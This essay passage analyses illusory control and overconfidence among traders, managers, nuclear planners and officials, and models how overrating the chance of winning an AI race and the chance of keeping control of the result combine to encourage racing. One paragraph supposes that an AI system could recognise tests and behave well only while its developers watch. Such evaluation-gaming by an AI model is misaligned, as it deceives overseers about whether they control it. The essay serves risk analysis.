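So expertise and money do not protect everyone from the illusion. But Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues compared traders only with one another, which leaves open whether the profession as a whole is more or less prone to it than other people. The objection that Gino and colleagues raised also applies here, because the traders had no actual control and one who answered carelessly would have appeared to overestimate it. Carelessness might also lower a trader's pay, so poor judgement in general could explain the results without any special role for illusory control.

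Pressing the keys to see what happened was reasonable. *Noise trading and the management of operational risk* (Willman, Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues, 2006) uses a study of 118 bank traders to explain why traders buy and sell far more than economic models predict. Traders guard what they know, and often the only way to test a hunch is to make a trade. Some trades that look pointless therefore yield useful information, although many economists regard the excess trading as irrational. An AI developer who tries an unproven safeguard is experimenting in much the same way.

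Experience does not reliably cure overconfidence in markets. Veteran currency dealers are about as overconfident as new ones. Traders also learn little about rare disasters from their results on ordinary days. In *What I Learned from Losing $200 Million*, an essay in the magazine Nautilus, a derivatives trader recalls losing almost that much in October 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. He writes that stress tests, which estimate how much a portfolio would lose in imagined crises, had given him an illusion of control. One trader's memoir is weak evidence, but anyone who relies on such tests could make the same mistake, because the tests cover only the crises that somebody has thought of.

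### Managers and founders

Unlike traders, managers often make decisions without numbers. March and Shapira (1987) found in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* that managers pay little attention to estimates of probability, based on studies of how executives think about risk. Managers also distinguish sharply between gambling and taking risks, which they see as part of the job. They believe they can improve the odds with skill and effort, whereas a gambler has to accept them.

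Managers can often reduce the risks they take. A company that launches a product can watch the sales, change the price or withdraw it, while a roulette player can do nothing once the ball is rolling. Managers' belief that they can control risk becomes an illusion when they extend it to dangers they cannot reduce. Someone who thinks like this may never estimate c. If asked about the chance of losing control of an AI system, they might describe their plans for preventing it. Those plans could sound like a high estimate of c even though nobody had tried to work out how likely they were to succeed.

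Zur Shapira later surveyed 700 managers for his book *Risk Taking*. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, they built scenarios instead of estimating probabilities, and the need to stay in control and avoid especially dangerous results strongly influenced them. That need can lead managers to avoid projects that might get out of hand, but only if they notice the danger. Illusory control could prevent them from noticing it.

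In *Cognitive biases, risk perception, and venture formation*, Simon, Houghton and Aquino (2000) looked for this effect in decisions to start a company. New companies are risky, but earlier research had found that founders are not especially willing to take risks knowingly, so they may underestimate the risk. The researchers gave 191 business students a case study of a possible new company and asked how risky it was and whether they would start it. Students more prone to illusory control saw less risk, and those who saw less risk were more willing to start the company. Overconfidence did not lower perceived risk in this study, although it did in a smaller one using the same method with 74 postgraduates.

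The students were not risking their own money. Some may also have rated the idea as both safer and easier to control because they liked it, in which case the illusion would not have caused their optimism. If Simon and colleagues are right, however, the people who start an AI race need not be reckless by temperament. They might refuse anything they recognised as a gamble, but join the race because they think they can manage its dangers.

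### The missiles in Cuba

Unlike the traders and founders in these studies, governments with nuclear weapons could cause harm on the scale that people fear from ASI, and they have had to control those weapons for decades. The most dangerous episode came in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, eventually agreed to remove them. In return, President John F. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

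The first accounts of the Cuban Missile Crisis came mostly from Kennedy's circle and described it as an American victory through brilliant crisis management. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, traces how historians came to see it as a dangerous draw that the two sides reached only after misconceptions, miscalculation, a last-minute compromise and good luck.

Luck here means that the outcome depended on things nobody in charge controlled. During the crisis, American destroyers dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface. Washington had told Moscow what this signal meant, but Moscow had not told the submarine's officers. They were exhausted, did not know what was happening above them and had a nuclear torpedo on board. If they had fired it at the destroyers, they would have used a nuclear weapon against the wishes of both Kennedy and Khrushchev. A general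 nuclear war might not have followed, because the torpedo could not reach the American mainland and Washington had no plan for answering such an attack with all-out war. But for some hours, neither leader could have stopped the officers from firing it.

Overconfidence among Kennedy's military advisers also made the crisis more dangerous. They kept pressing for a full-scale invasion of Cuba without knowing that Soviet troops there had short-range nuclear weapons. Chatham House, a British research institute, cites their advice in a discussion of overconfidence, along with Norbert Schwarz's finding that people trust their intuition more when they feel powerful.

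Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that people have failed to learn from nuclear crises. In his view, officials and scholars overestimate how far anyone can control such a crisis, and this overconfidence is itself dangerous. Leaders who expect to manage a crisis have less reason to avoid one. He thinks the problem has become more pressing now that the last senior witness of the Cuban missile crisis has died. He also criticizes researchers for often extrapolating from theory and getting the facts about nuclear crises wrong. He uses unpublished French documents to show how France experienced the Cuban crisis and has reinterpreted it since.

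France matters to Pelopidas's argument because some sources of overconfidence are particularly acute there. He rejects the common assumption that the mere presence of nuclear weapons automatically frightens leaders into caution. If he is right, people who count on fear to make leaders careful in the next crisis will think crises are more manageable than they are.

### The case for competent management

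Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later said that the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war because they "lucked out". Hatfield (2013), in *Luck in war*, contrasts this with the claim by Donald Rumsfeld, a later defence secretary, that resolve and courage, not fate or luck, won the Cold War. But Rumsfeld was explaining why one side won, while McNamara was explaining why both sides survived. Resolve could have decided the contest while luck prevented a nuclear war, just as an AI developer could win a race through skill and then keep control of its system by luck.

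A more direct reply to Pelopidas comes from the tradition of the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who argued that nuclear weapons make leaders careful because a mistake would be so terrible. On this reading, the decades without nuclear war reflect competent management, since leaders have backed away in every crisis. Kennedy, for example, rejected the invasion his advisers proposed and accepted a compromise. Even the near misses can count as evidence that the system works, because somebody stopped each of them.

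The case of the Soviet submarine B-59 shows how hard it is to settle with examples whether control or luck has prevented nuclear war. By most accounts, Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, argued against firing the submarine's nuclear torpedo. Supporters of deterrence can credit the training and discipline of Soviet officers, while sceptics can reply that nobody had put Arkhipov aboard to prevent a nuclear war and that another officer might have agreed to fire.

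### How much survival proves

Rose McDermott warns in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* that deterrence may fail in future even though it has held so far. Still, such a long record must count for something, and a simple calculation shows roughly how much. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, and the 77 years since then have passed without a nuclear war. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of such a record would be:

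chance of 77 years without nuclear war = (1 − yearly risk)^77

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 5% | 2% |

The absence of nuclear war so far is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, because a risk that high would almost certainly have led to war by now. It is much weaker evidence on whether the risk is 0.1% or 1%. Someone who first thought those two figures equally likely should now consider the lower one about twice as likely as the higher. Yet the chance of a nuclear war in the next 77 years is 7% if the yearly risk is 0.1%, and 54% if it is 1%. The risk has also varied, and was surely higher in October 1962 than in a quiet year, so an average over the past may be a poor guide to the next crisis.

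Even proof that the risk of nuclear war had been low would not show that good management kept it low. By the measure used in the button-and-light experiments, leaders' control is the probability of peace with careful management minus the probability of peace without it. We cannot observe the second probability, because those 77 years happened only once. If no government ever wanted a nuclear war, less careful leaders might also have kept the peace.

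Past survival is also harder to interpret when a failure would have killed the people who might have learned from it. Historians can exist only if humanity has survived, so they will always find a record of survival. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the record as evidence. The problem matters less for nuclear war, which many people would probably survive, than for a loss of control over AI that ended in human extinction.

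### How sure officials are of what they know

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman (2025) measures a different weakness in the people who advise governments on such dangers. Between 2015 and 2023, he surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were attending advanced courses at Canadian, Norwegian, American and NATO military colleges. Many were officers at about the rank of colonel, and others came from foreign ministries and intelligence agencies. They made 63,130 estimates, about 33 each, of how likely various statements were to be true.

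When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. About 96% of them would have scored better had they been less certain of every answer. Members of the public who took the same survey online did about as badly. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, had been only moderately overconfident, since events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time.

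Friedman's surveys measured overprecision, not illusory control. The officials could not affect whether the statements were true, so their answers don't show whether they exaggerate their own influence. The results still bear on c, because an official who says that a laboratory has a 90% chance of keeping control of its AI is making an estimate under uncertainty. When people in this line of work have given estimates of 90%, they have been right much less often than that.

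Friedman found that officials were especially prone to false positives, meaning they too readily accepted untrue statements. He suggests that this may help explain why states both overrate their chances of victory and exaggerate threats. Officials might therefore be too ready to believe both that a rival is about to build ASI and that their own country's safeguards will hold.

These were quick answers to a survey, however, and governments do not usually act on an official's first guess. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found the analysts underconfident. Friedman cites their work and two smaller studies with mixed results. Intelligence agencies may correct some of their staff's overconfidence before a judgement reaches a minister, and may sometimes overcorrect.

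### What AI developers can learn from results

McDermott explains that weather forecasters predict rain well because they make frequent predictions and soon learn whether they were right. They do worse with rarer events such as hurricanes. Traders also get frequent feedback, while nuclear planners have hardly any data. Users show AI developers every day whether a model follows instructions, so mistaken beliefs about its ordinary behaviour should not last long, though the traders' results suggest that a few people will hold on to them. Developers have no such feedback about controlling a decisive system, because nobody has yet kept or lost control of one.

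The calculation about nuclear war also applies to a developer's record. A firm that has kept control of nine models in a row would have had a 39% chance of doing so even if each model had a 10% chance of escaping its control, and the tenth model will be more capable than any of those nine.

Clear failures do not always shake people's confidence in a technology they are promoting. McDermott's example is the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft whose crashes have killed more than sixty people. Its early supporters insisted that the engineers could overcome the problems and that the known risks were worth taking, but the aircraft was repeatedly grounded afterward. She adds that looking for flaws is especially unwelcome when finding them might cost the developers money.

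Unlike nuclear planners, AI developers can repeat their experiments, which is a great advantage. A laboratory can put copies of a model through the same situation thousands of times, with and without a safeguard, whereas no one can rerun the Cuban Missile Crisis with different advisers.

The comparison fails if an AI system has goals of its own. Traders and nuclear planners face human opponents who try to deceive them, but the tools they have to control don't try to deceive them. A warhead does not behave differently because an inspector is watching, and the line on the traders' chart could not follow their keystrokes to win their trust. An AI system that recognised a test might behave well while it needed its developers' approval and stop once they no longer checked, so they could believe they controlled it when they did not.

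## Whether the two biases occur in the same people

The argument about combined errors concerns an actor that overrates both p, its chance of being first, and c, its chance of keeping control if it wins. Evidence that each error is common does not show how often the same people make both. Suppose 60% of those who run AI programmes overrate p and 60% overrate c. The share who make both errors is 36% if the errors are unrelated, 60% if the same people always make both, and 20% if the errors overlap as little as possible.

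### Three illusions on one list

Kahneman and Renshon (2009) argue in *Hawkish Biases* that nearly all the biases psychologists had recently discovered make people more hawkish, meaning more suspicious, more aggressive and less willing to cooperate in a conflict than an objective observer would think right. These biases include three "positive illusions": an inflated view of one's own abilities, the illusion of control, and unrealistic optimism about the future.

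They also suggest how one of these illusions could contribute to another. In a contest, people under an illusion of control believe the result depends mostly on what they do, even when it depends just as much on their competitors. A laboratory that thought this way would focus on its own progress, neglect its rivals', and overrate p. If it also believed its own efforts would determine how its AI system behaved, it would overrate c.

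Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found in 1999 that people neglect their competitors. Participants in their experiment chose whether to enter a market with room for only a few firms. The top-ranked entrants shared $50 and every other entrant lost $10, so if there was room for four, the group as a whole lost money once ten people entered. Chance decided the ranking in some rounds and skill decided it in others. More people entered when skill decided it, and the difference was greatest among those who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. According to Collins, in *Overconfidence*, these volunteers seem to have overlooked that the others had also volunteered because they thought they were skilled. The founders of AI laboratories have selected themselves in much the same way.

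Grieco and Hogarth explain excess entry without appealing to overconfidence. They suggest that people like bets with unknown odds when the uncertainty is about something they feel competent at, and their experiment supported this. If they are right, someone could enter an AI race with an accurate estimate of p.

Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues linked confidence in winning to aggression in a wargame study published in 2006 and described by Kahneman and Renshon. People from the Cambridge, Massachusetts, area ranked themselves against the other players, then ran imaginary countries for six rounds, in each of which they could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. Players were generally too optimistic, and those who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be overconfident, although this link was statistically significant only for men. The rankings measured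 overplacement, so we cannot tell from them whether the attackers also had an illusion of control.

Kahneman and Renshon note that most of their evidence comes from experiments that had nothing to do with conflict, and they offer the biases as hypotheses for historians to check against what leaders believed at the time. They also mention a study in which Japanese participants showed much less unrealistic optimism than Canadians, so results from North America may be a poor guide to the Chinese side of a race with the United States.

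### What the critics say

Kahneman and Renshon first made their case in *Foreign Policy* in 2007, and the magazine published a debate about it, which Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* summarises. The journalist Matthew Continetti objected that doves show the same biases as often as hawks do, because they take an adversary's docility at face value just as hawks take its hostility. Matthew Yglesias, another journalist, defended the article's conclusion by arguing that most decisions to go to war have been mistakes for at least one side. That does not really answer Continetti, because a list of wars leaves out the occasions when leaders made concessions they should have refused.

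A review on the economics site Econlib called the 2009 chapter a big improvement but made a similar complaint. Kahneman and Renshon admit that hindsight may have affected their judgement, but they never ask of each bias whether it could also make people dovish. Some of the positive illusions could. Kahneman and Renshon themselves say that people can be too optimistic about negotiating a peaceful settlement. A government that overestimated its influence over events might put too much trust in a treaty on AI, so even an actor with all three illusions would not necessarily race.

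Neither critic mentions that the experiments behind the list tested different people, usually for one bias at a time. The results support the view that each bias is common, but they can't be used to distinguish between the 20% and the 60% in the example above.

### Could they be one bias?

Studies that measure two beliefs in the same people give more direct evidence. *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias* (Klein and Helweg-Larsen, 2002) combined 27 samples of people who had judged whether bad events were more likely to happen to them or to others. The more control people thought they had over future events, the more optimistic they were about themselves. The strength of the link varied with people's nationality, whether they were students, how much risk they faced and how researchers measured optimism. Dickinson College's *Overview of Moderators*, a summary of Helweg-Larsen's research,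 adds that feeling in control seems mainly to change people's estimates of their own risk rather than the average person's.

Both beliefs that Klein and Helweg-Larsen compared correspond to c, so their finding does not support the combined argument, although it appears to. A developer who feels in control of a system and therefore expects no disaster has made one mistake, about c. The meta-analysis does not show whether that developer would also expect to beat its rivals.

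Frank McKenna's study of drivers and passengers raises the possibility that apparent unrealistic optimism is just an illusion of control. He designed the study to separate the two: someone who is generally optimistic should expect to avoid accidents as either a driver or a passenger, while someone with an illusion of control should feel safer only when driving. His participants felt safer than average only when they imagined driving, so McKenna concluded that the illusion of control explained the results and found no sign of general optimism.

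If McKenna is right, anyone who cites unrealistic optimism and illusory control as separate reasons to distrust AI developers may be counting one bias twice, and the two sets of studies would provide less evidence than they seem to. But people who overrated p would usually overrate c as well, which moves the example towards 60%. McKenna's account also predicts that a laboratory will be overconfident about winning if it thinks its own engineers will decide the race, but not if it thinks the race depends on how many chips a supplier sends it.

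Shepperd, Carroll and colleagues (2002) reviewed this explanation in *Exploring the Causes of Comparative Optimism* and found that it lacked support. Most of the evidence for it was indirect, and direct tests had failed. In one of these tests, by Hoorens and Smits, participants thought they had more control over important outcomes than other people did, and that they faced less risk. But the strength of their illusion of control was uncorrelated with their optimism about risk.

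That result is hard to reconcile with Klein and Helweg-Larsen's 27 samples. The measures may explain part of the difference, because Hoorens and Smits looked at how much more control people attributed to themselves than to others, while Klein and Helweg-Larsen looked at how much control people felt they had.

Some of the optimism may not be an error. *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (2011) shows that unbiased answers can look optimistic for purely statistical reasons. Suppose 95 people in 100 have a 1% risk of some illness and the other five have an 81% risk. The average risk is 5%, so 95 people can truthfully call theirs below average. If they answer −1 on a scale from −3 to +3, and the other five answer +3, the group's average is −0.8, even though nobody has made a mistake. McKenna's results could have arisen similarly, since a few very bad drivers would skew the average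 risk for drivers but not for passengers.

### What happens when a task is hard

Moore and Healy give a different reason to doubt that the two errors go together. They found that on hard tasks, people overestimate how well they did but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, both errors reverse.

A student expects to get 6 out of 10 on a quiz, but it turns out to be very hard and everyone scores 2. The student has only a rough sense of how badly it went, so guesses 4 for their own score. They know even less about how the others did, so they guess 5 for them, closer to what they first expected. After an easy quiz on which everyone scores 10, the same student would guess too low for themselves and even lower for the others.

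| | Hard quiz | Easy quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Score the student expected for everyone | 6 | 6 |
| Score everyone got | 2 | 10 |
| Student's guess for self | 4 | 8 |
| Student's guess for others | 5 | 7 |
| Overestimation | +2 | −2 |
| Overplacement | −1 | +1 |

Overestimation here is the guess minus the true score. Moore and Healy calculate overplacement as follows, so that people who really are better than others don't count as overconfident:

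overplacement = (guess for self − guess for others) − (own score − others' score)

On the hard quiz, this comes to (4 − 5) − (2 − 2), or −1. A student who is unsure of their own score, and even less sure of other people's, can make these mistakes without being vain or anxious.

Moore and Healy tested this by giving 82 participants 18 ten-question trivia quizzes each, and paying them for good scores and for accurate guesses about scores. On the hard quizzes, participants scored 0.71 on average but thought they had scored 1.50, and they placed themselves 1.36 points too low relative to a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the easy quizzes, they scored 8.86 on average but thought they had scored 8.64, and they placed themselves 0.48 points too high. Across the 18 quizzes, the correlation between overestimation and overplacement was −0.64. The errors did not steadily shrink with practice,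 even though participants learned the true scores after every quiz.

Within any one quiz, people who overestimated their scores also tended to overplace themselves, with an average correlation of 0.29. Moore and Healy call the reason trivial: a person's guess about their own score goes into both calculations, so an inflated guess raises both. A survey of AI executives could find a similar correlation if they answered the questions about winning and about control from the same general opinion of their company's engineers.

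Moore and Healy also review research showing that people can be very pessimistic about hard contests. In one study, participants put their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz about the native plants of the Amazon at 6% on average. Somebody has to win unless there is a tie, so the average should be close to 50%. In negotiations, buyers and sellers each think that a deadline hurts them and helps the other side. Competing laboratories could likewise each believe that a shared shortage of chips or electricity will hold them back more than their rivals.

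Moore and Healy's theory offers another explanation for McKenna's findings about drivers. Experienced drivers find driving easy and think they are better than average, while beginners find it difficult and think they are worse, even though they control the car too. So being in control isn't enough to make people feel superior. Passengers have no special knowledge of how well a stranger will drive, so they have no reason to rate their own risk differently from anyone else's.

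Collins reports that when Moore and colleagues repeated the market-entry research in 2007, too many people entered industries that looked easy to compete in, and too few entered those that looked hard. This makes it risky to apply Camerer and Lovallo's result to AI, since training the most advanced models looks hard.

Overplacement is still common. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) combined 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants and found a strong tendency for people to rate themselves better than their average peer. The tendency was stronger for personality traits than for abilities. If the same holds for AI developers, they will overrate their own responsibility, relative to their rivals', more than they overrate their engineers. Overrating their responsibility would lead them to think their own c is higher than a rival's r, and overrating their engineers would raise p.

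### Fate for the race, control for the system

A leader can also feel powerless over one part of a dangerous undertaking and fully in control of another. In *The Iron Dice*, Dominic Tierney (2024) argues that leaders claim too much control over good outcomes and too little over bad ones, because this protects their self-image. Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser regarded the Suez Crisis of 1956 as a personal victory, but after Israel defeated Egypt in 1967, he compared his country to a man hit by a car or a tram.

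Tierney cites an experiment with a button and a light. People who were ready to act claimed a good deal of control over the light when it came on often, but were much more sceptical when it came on rarely. His theory would explain this, but so would the outcome density effect, in which frequent success makes people feel in control whether or not they have a self-image to protect.

The part of Tierney's argument most relevant to AI is that leaders can believe nobody can prevent a war and still be confident of managing the battlefield. Starting a war attracts blame, so they have a motive to attribute it to fate, but fighting one well counts as professional skill. In 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, expected a general war to destroy civilisation in almost all of Europe for decades. German leaders nevertheless convinced themselves that the decision was out of their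 hands. Tierney thinks such fatalism makes war more likely, because leaders who consider it inevitable ask only whether it would be better to fight now or later.

A developer who says that superintelligence is inevitable but that its own system will be safe makes a similar division. Taking part in a dangerous race invites blame, and the developer attributes the race to forces that no one can stop. But it claims to be effective at keeping the system under control, which is a matter of engineering. These two beliefs do not require a high estimate of p, because the developer can believe that someone will build superintelligence without believing that it will be the one to do so.

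The two statements can also both be true. A single company may have little influence over whether anyone builds superintelligence and a great deal over how it trains its own models. Tierney accepts that fatalism is sometimes accurate and sometimes just rhetoric. He looks for signs of a real bias, such as leaders who say the same things in private and ignore evidence that they have a choice. It would be more suspicious if a company took credit for the medical advances AI will bring while denying any effect on the speed of the race.

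Tierney's theory may fit AI companies only loosely. He developed it to explain war, and tested it on Germany and Britain before the First World War and on Japan and the United States before the Second. These tests were a first check on whether the idea deserved more research. He also expects extreme fatalism mainly from autocrats, because elected leaders have to answer their critics and can blame other people.

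### Which beliefs go together

Moore and Healy's results show how the two errors change with the difficulty of a single task. An AI race involves two tasks, building a powerful system and controlling it, and one may be much harder than the other. If their theory holds for AI developers, the errors will depend on how much harder or easier each task is than the developers expected.

| | Control is harder than expected | Control is easier than expected |
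|---|---|---|
| **Building is easier than expected** | Overrates its position in the race and its control | Overrates its position, underrates its control |
| **Building is harder than expected** | Underrates its position, overrates its control | Underrates both |

The combined argument applies to the top left-hand case, in which AI advances faster and proves harder to control than developers expected. The same developers could then make both errors, even though the two errors move in opposite directions on any single task. In the case below it, the actor trusts its control too much but fears it is behind, and might still race out of fear.

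The quiz results apply to guesses people made after attempting the questions, but no one has yet attempted to control a decisive system. Before each quiz, knowing nothing specific about it, participants expected an average score of 5.36 both for themselves and for the other person. On the hard quizzes, they went on to score an average of only 0.71. So people can greatly overestimate how well they will do on a task they have not tried, without expecting to do better than their competitors.

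Participants were also too certain of their estimates. Their ranges for the scores should have contained the true score about 90% of the time but did so 73% of the time. This overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty, so it is the error most likely to affect beliefs about both p and c. But an actor can just as easily be too certain that it is behind as that it is ahead.

The evidence thus supports overrated control combined with doubts about winning more than it supports overconfidence about both. Moore and Healy produced the first combination in an experiment, though with quiz scores, and Tierney describes a version of it among leaders who went to war. Support for the second comes mostly from lists of common biases and from the "core overconfidence" that Lawson, Larrick and Soll found to vary from person to person. Such a general tendency would make some people overrate both p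 and c. None of these studies measured the same people's confidence both in winning a race and in controlling what they would win.

In an organisation, different people can make the two errors. A company's strategists might overrate its lead while its safety team overrates its methods, and a chief executive who accepted both reports would act on both errors. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a simulation study of overconfidence in war, cites evidence that groups and states exaggerate their capabilities and their control even more than individuals do.

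## How the two errors combine in the expected value of winning

An actor deciding whether to race has to combine p, its chance of being first, with c, its chance of keeping control if it is first. If it misestimates both, the size of the resulting error depends on the value it assigns to outcomes other than winning and keeping control, especially winning and then losing control. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative because nobody knows the true values.

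### When only a controlled win has value

Suppose a controlled win is worth 1 and everything else is worth nothing. An actor that comes second gets nothing, and so does one that comes first and loses control. The expected value of racing is then:

value of racing = p × c

If p and c are both really 0.5, racing is worth 0.25. Suppose the actor could instead sign a treaty that guarantees it a quarter of the gains. If the value of a share is its square root, as in the earlier treaty example, that quarter is worth 0.5, twice as much as racing.

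| The actor's beliefs | p | c | Racing seems worth | The actor prefers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Sign |
| Too confident of winning | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | Sign |
| Too confident of control | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | Sign |
| Too confident of both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | Race |

Together, the two errors make racing look better than the treaty, though neither does so alone. Each belief is 1.6 times too high, so the value of racing looks 1.6 × 1.6, or 2.56, times too high. An adviser who checked only one belief could truthfully report that its error alone would not change the decision.

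This result depends on the size of the guaranteed share. With these beliefs, the actor rejects a treaty that offers between 16% and 41% of the gains only if it makes both errors. One error is enough if the treaty offers somewhat less, and below about 6% racing really is the better choice. Above 41%, the actor signs even if it makes both errors.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar model of states deciding whether to break an agreement on AI. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both sides. If a state values technological dominance at 2 and defeat at 0, cheating is worthwhile only if its chance of winning without a catastrophe is above 50%. The beliefs in the table would then lead to the same four choices. The model's catastrophes include war and misuse as well as loss of control. A cheating state's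 chance of winning depends on how soon others notice. It might be close to 50% if they notice quickly, and much higher if the state can first build a big lead. A state that overrates its ability to hide its cheating will therefore overrate p.

Overconfidence can also compound within c. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions on which Google's safety plan of April 2025 depends, and argues that the plan fails if any of them fails. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all eight would hold 43% of the time. Someone who overestimated each chance by five percentage points, at 95%, would expect the plan to work 66% of the time, which is 23 points too high. Backups reduce the problem, and Google's plan has some. For example, the plan can survive a failure to align an early "bootstrapper" AI if misalignment is easy to spot.

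### When losing control is worse than losing the race

Most people who worry about loss of control think it would be far worse than coming second. Suppose that losing the race is still worth 0, but that winning and then losing control costs D. The formula becomes:

value of racing = p × (c − (1 − c) × D)

The part in brackets is the value of winning. The winner has probability c of keeping control and getting 1, and probability 1 − c of losing control and suffering D. The model by Roussel and colleagues contains the same expression, plus a term for what happens if the rival wins, which is zero if the rival keeps control and takes all the gains. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) gives the first state to deploy AGI a payoff of the same form.

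With D = 2, the same four sets of beliefs give very different results.

| The actor's beliefs | p | c | Winning seems worth | Racing seems worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Too confident of winning | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.40 |
| Too confident of control | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Too confident of both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

Suppose the winner has only an even chance of keeping control of its AI, and that these odds make victory a bad outcome in expectation. An actor that knows this but overrates its chance of winning is less keen to race than an actor with accurate beliefs, because it thinks the bad outcome is more likely. If it also overrates its control, victory looks like a good outcome, and confidence in winning then makes racing more attractive.

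Winning is worth having only if the expression in brackets is above zero, which requires:

c > D / (1 + D)

With D = 2, more confidence in winning makes racing look better if c is above two thirds and worse if c is below it. The two biases simply multiply only when loss of control does no extra harm. Otherwise, the actor's belief about control determines whether more confidence in winning encourages or discourages racing.

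The errors still reinforce each other. In the table, overrating p alone lowers the apparent value of racing by 0.15, and overrating c alone raises it by 0.45. Those changes add up to 0.30, but making both errors raises the value by 0.57. An actor that already overestimates its ability to control its AI is therefore most affected by exaggerated reports of its lead.

The threshold rises quickly with the harm.

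| Harm from loss of control, D | Winning is worth having if c is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 99% |

If racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, as Roussel and colleagues assume, winning is worthwhile as long as D is less than about 5.7. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If he is right, winning such a race is worse than losing it to a rival that keeps control, even if D is only 1.

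At the bottom of the table, tiny differences in c matter a great deal. If a firm puts its chance of keeping control between 97% and 99%, and D is 50, winning is worth −0.53 at the lower figure and 0.49 at the upper one. The firm might consider that range narrow, but it still can't tell whether it should want to win.

Beliefs about D matter too. Roussel and colleagues point out that states act on the cost they perceive, which may differ from the real one. A state that correctly put c at 80% and didn't overrate its lead would still want to win if it thought D was 2, and that would be a serious mistake if D was really 10.

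### Winning can be worth having and still not worth racing for

The threshold compares winning with getting nothing, but an actor usually has better alternatives. If the treaty worth 0.5 is still on offer and D is 2, even the actor that makes both errors will sign, because it values racing at only 0.32. An actor that correctly puts p at 0.5 would have to be certain of control to be indifferent between racing and the treaty. One that puts p at 0.8 would race only if it put c above 0.875. The possibility of catastrophe therefore means that an actor needs a larger illusion of control to reject the treaty.

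Pausing can also be a better choice than racing. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses develops ASI more slowly but with no risk of losing control. If two evenly matched states both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance is about 82% by their formulas, assuming a winner-takes-all contest and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they illustrate. The racer also takes on a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, so racing beats pausing only if D is less than about 1.6. When D is about 1.6, winning is worth having for any c above 62%, but even with c at 85%, the racer does no better than it would by pausing.

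Sometimes p hardly matters. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes an example in which the United States is about to develop ASI and is 90% confident that it can control the system. It believes there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, and it regards a Chinese ASI as equally disastrous whether or not China controls it. A state that cares above all about its own survival will accept a 10% risk to avoid a 20% one. The United States has all but won, so the decision depends on c. If American officials had overrated their control and the true figure was 75%, going ahead would expose the country to a 25% risk to avoid a 20% one.

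### A fast plan and a slow plan

In both formulas, p and c must describe the same plan, because both numbers change depending on whether an actor runs the race slowly and carefully or fast and carelessly.

| Plan | p | c | Worth if only a controlled win counts | Worth if D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Fast | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | −0.88 |
| The better number from each | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

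The last row takes p from the fast plan and c from the slow one, so it describes a plan that doesn't exist. Each estimate is accurate for its own plan, but an actor that combines them will be as overconfident as one that makes both errors. This could easily happen in a large organisation if the strategists estimate p assuming the engineers will go at full speed, the safety team estimates c assuming it will get all the time it has asked for, and the board multiplies the two.

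Industry promises could encourage the same mistake. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI and Google, agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the accord does not limit how fast they develop AI. A signatory might raise its estimate of c because of the audits, but that would be justified only to the extent that audits help a company still developing AI at full speed.

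### How much speed costs

One argument that c falls as speed rises comes from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). If racing doubles the pace of development, each generation of AI lasts half as long before a stronger one replaces it, so researchers have half as long to study it and use it for safety work. They therefore reach every level of capability knowing less about safety than they would have without racing.

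Racing also makes some safety research less useful. Many researchers work on tests that reveal whether a system is dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, drawing on work by Joe Carlsmith, argue that these tests help only if the developer can stop when a system fails one. A company that would fall too far behind by stopping gains little from a warning. An estimate of c that counts the full benefit of these tests therefore assumes that the company is willing to stop and accept a lower p.

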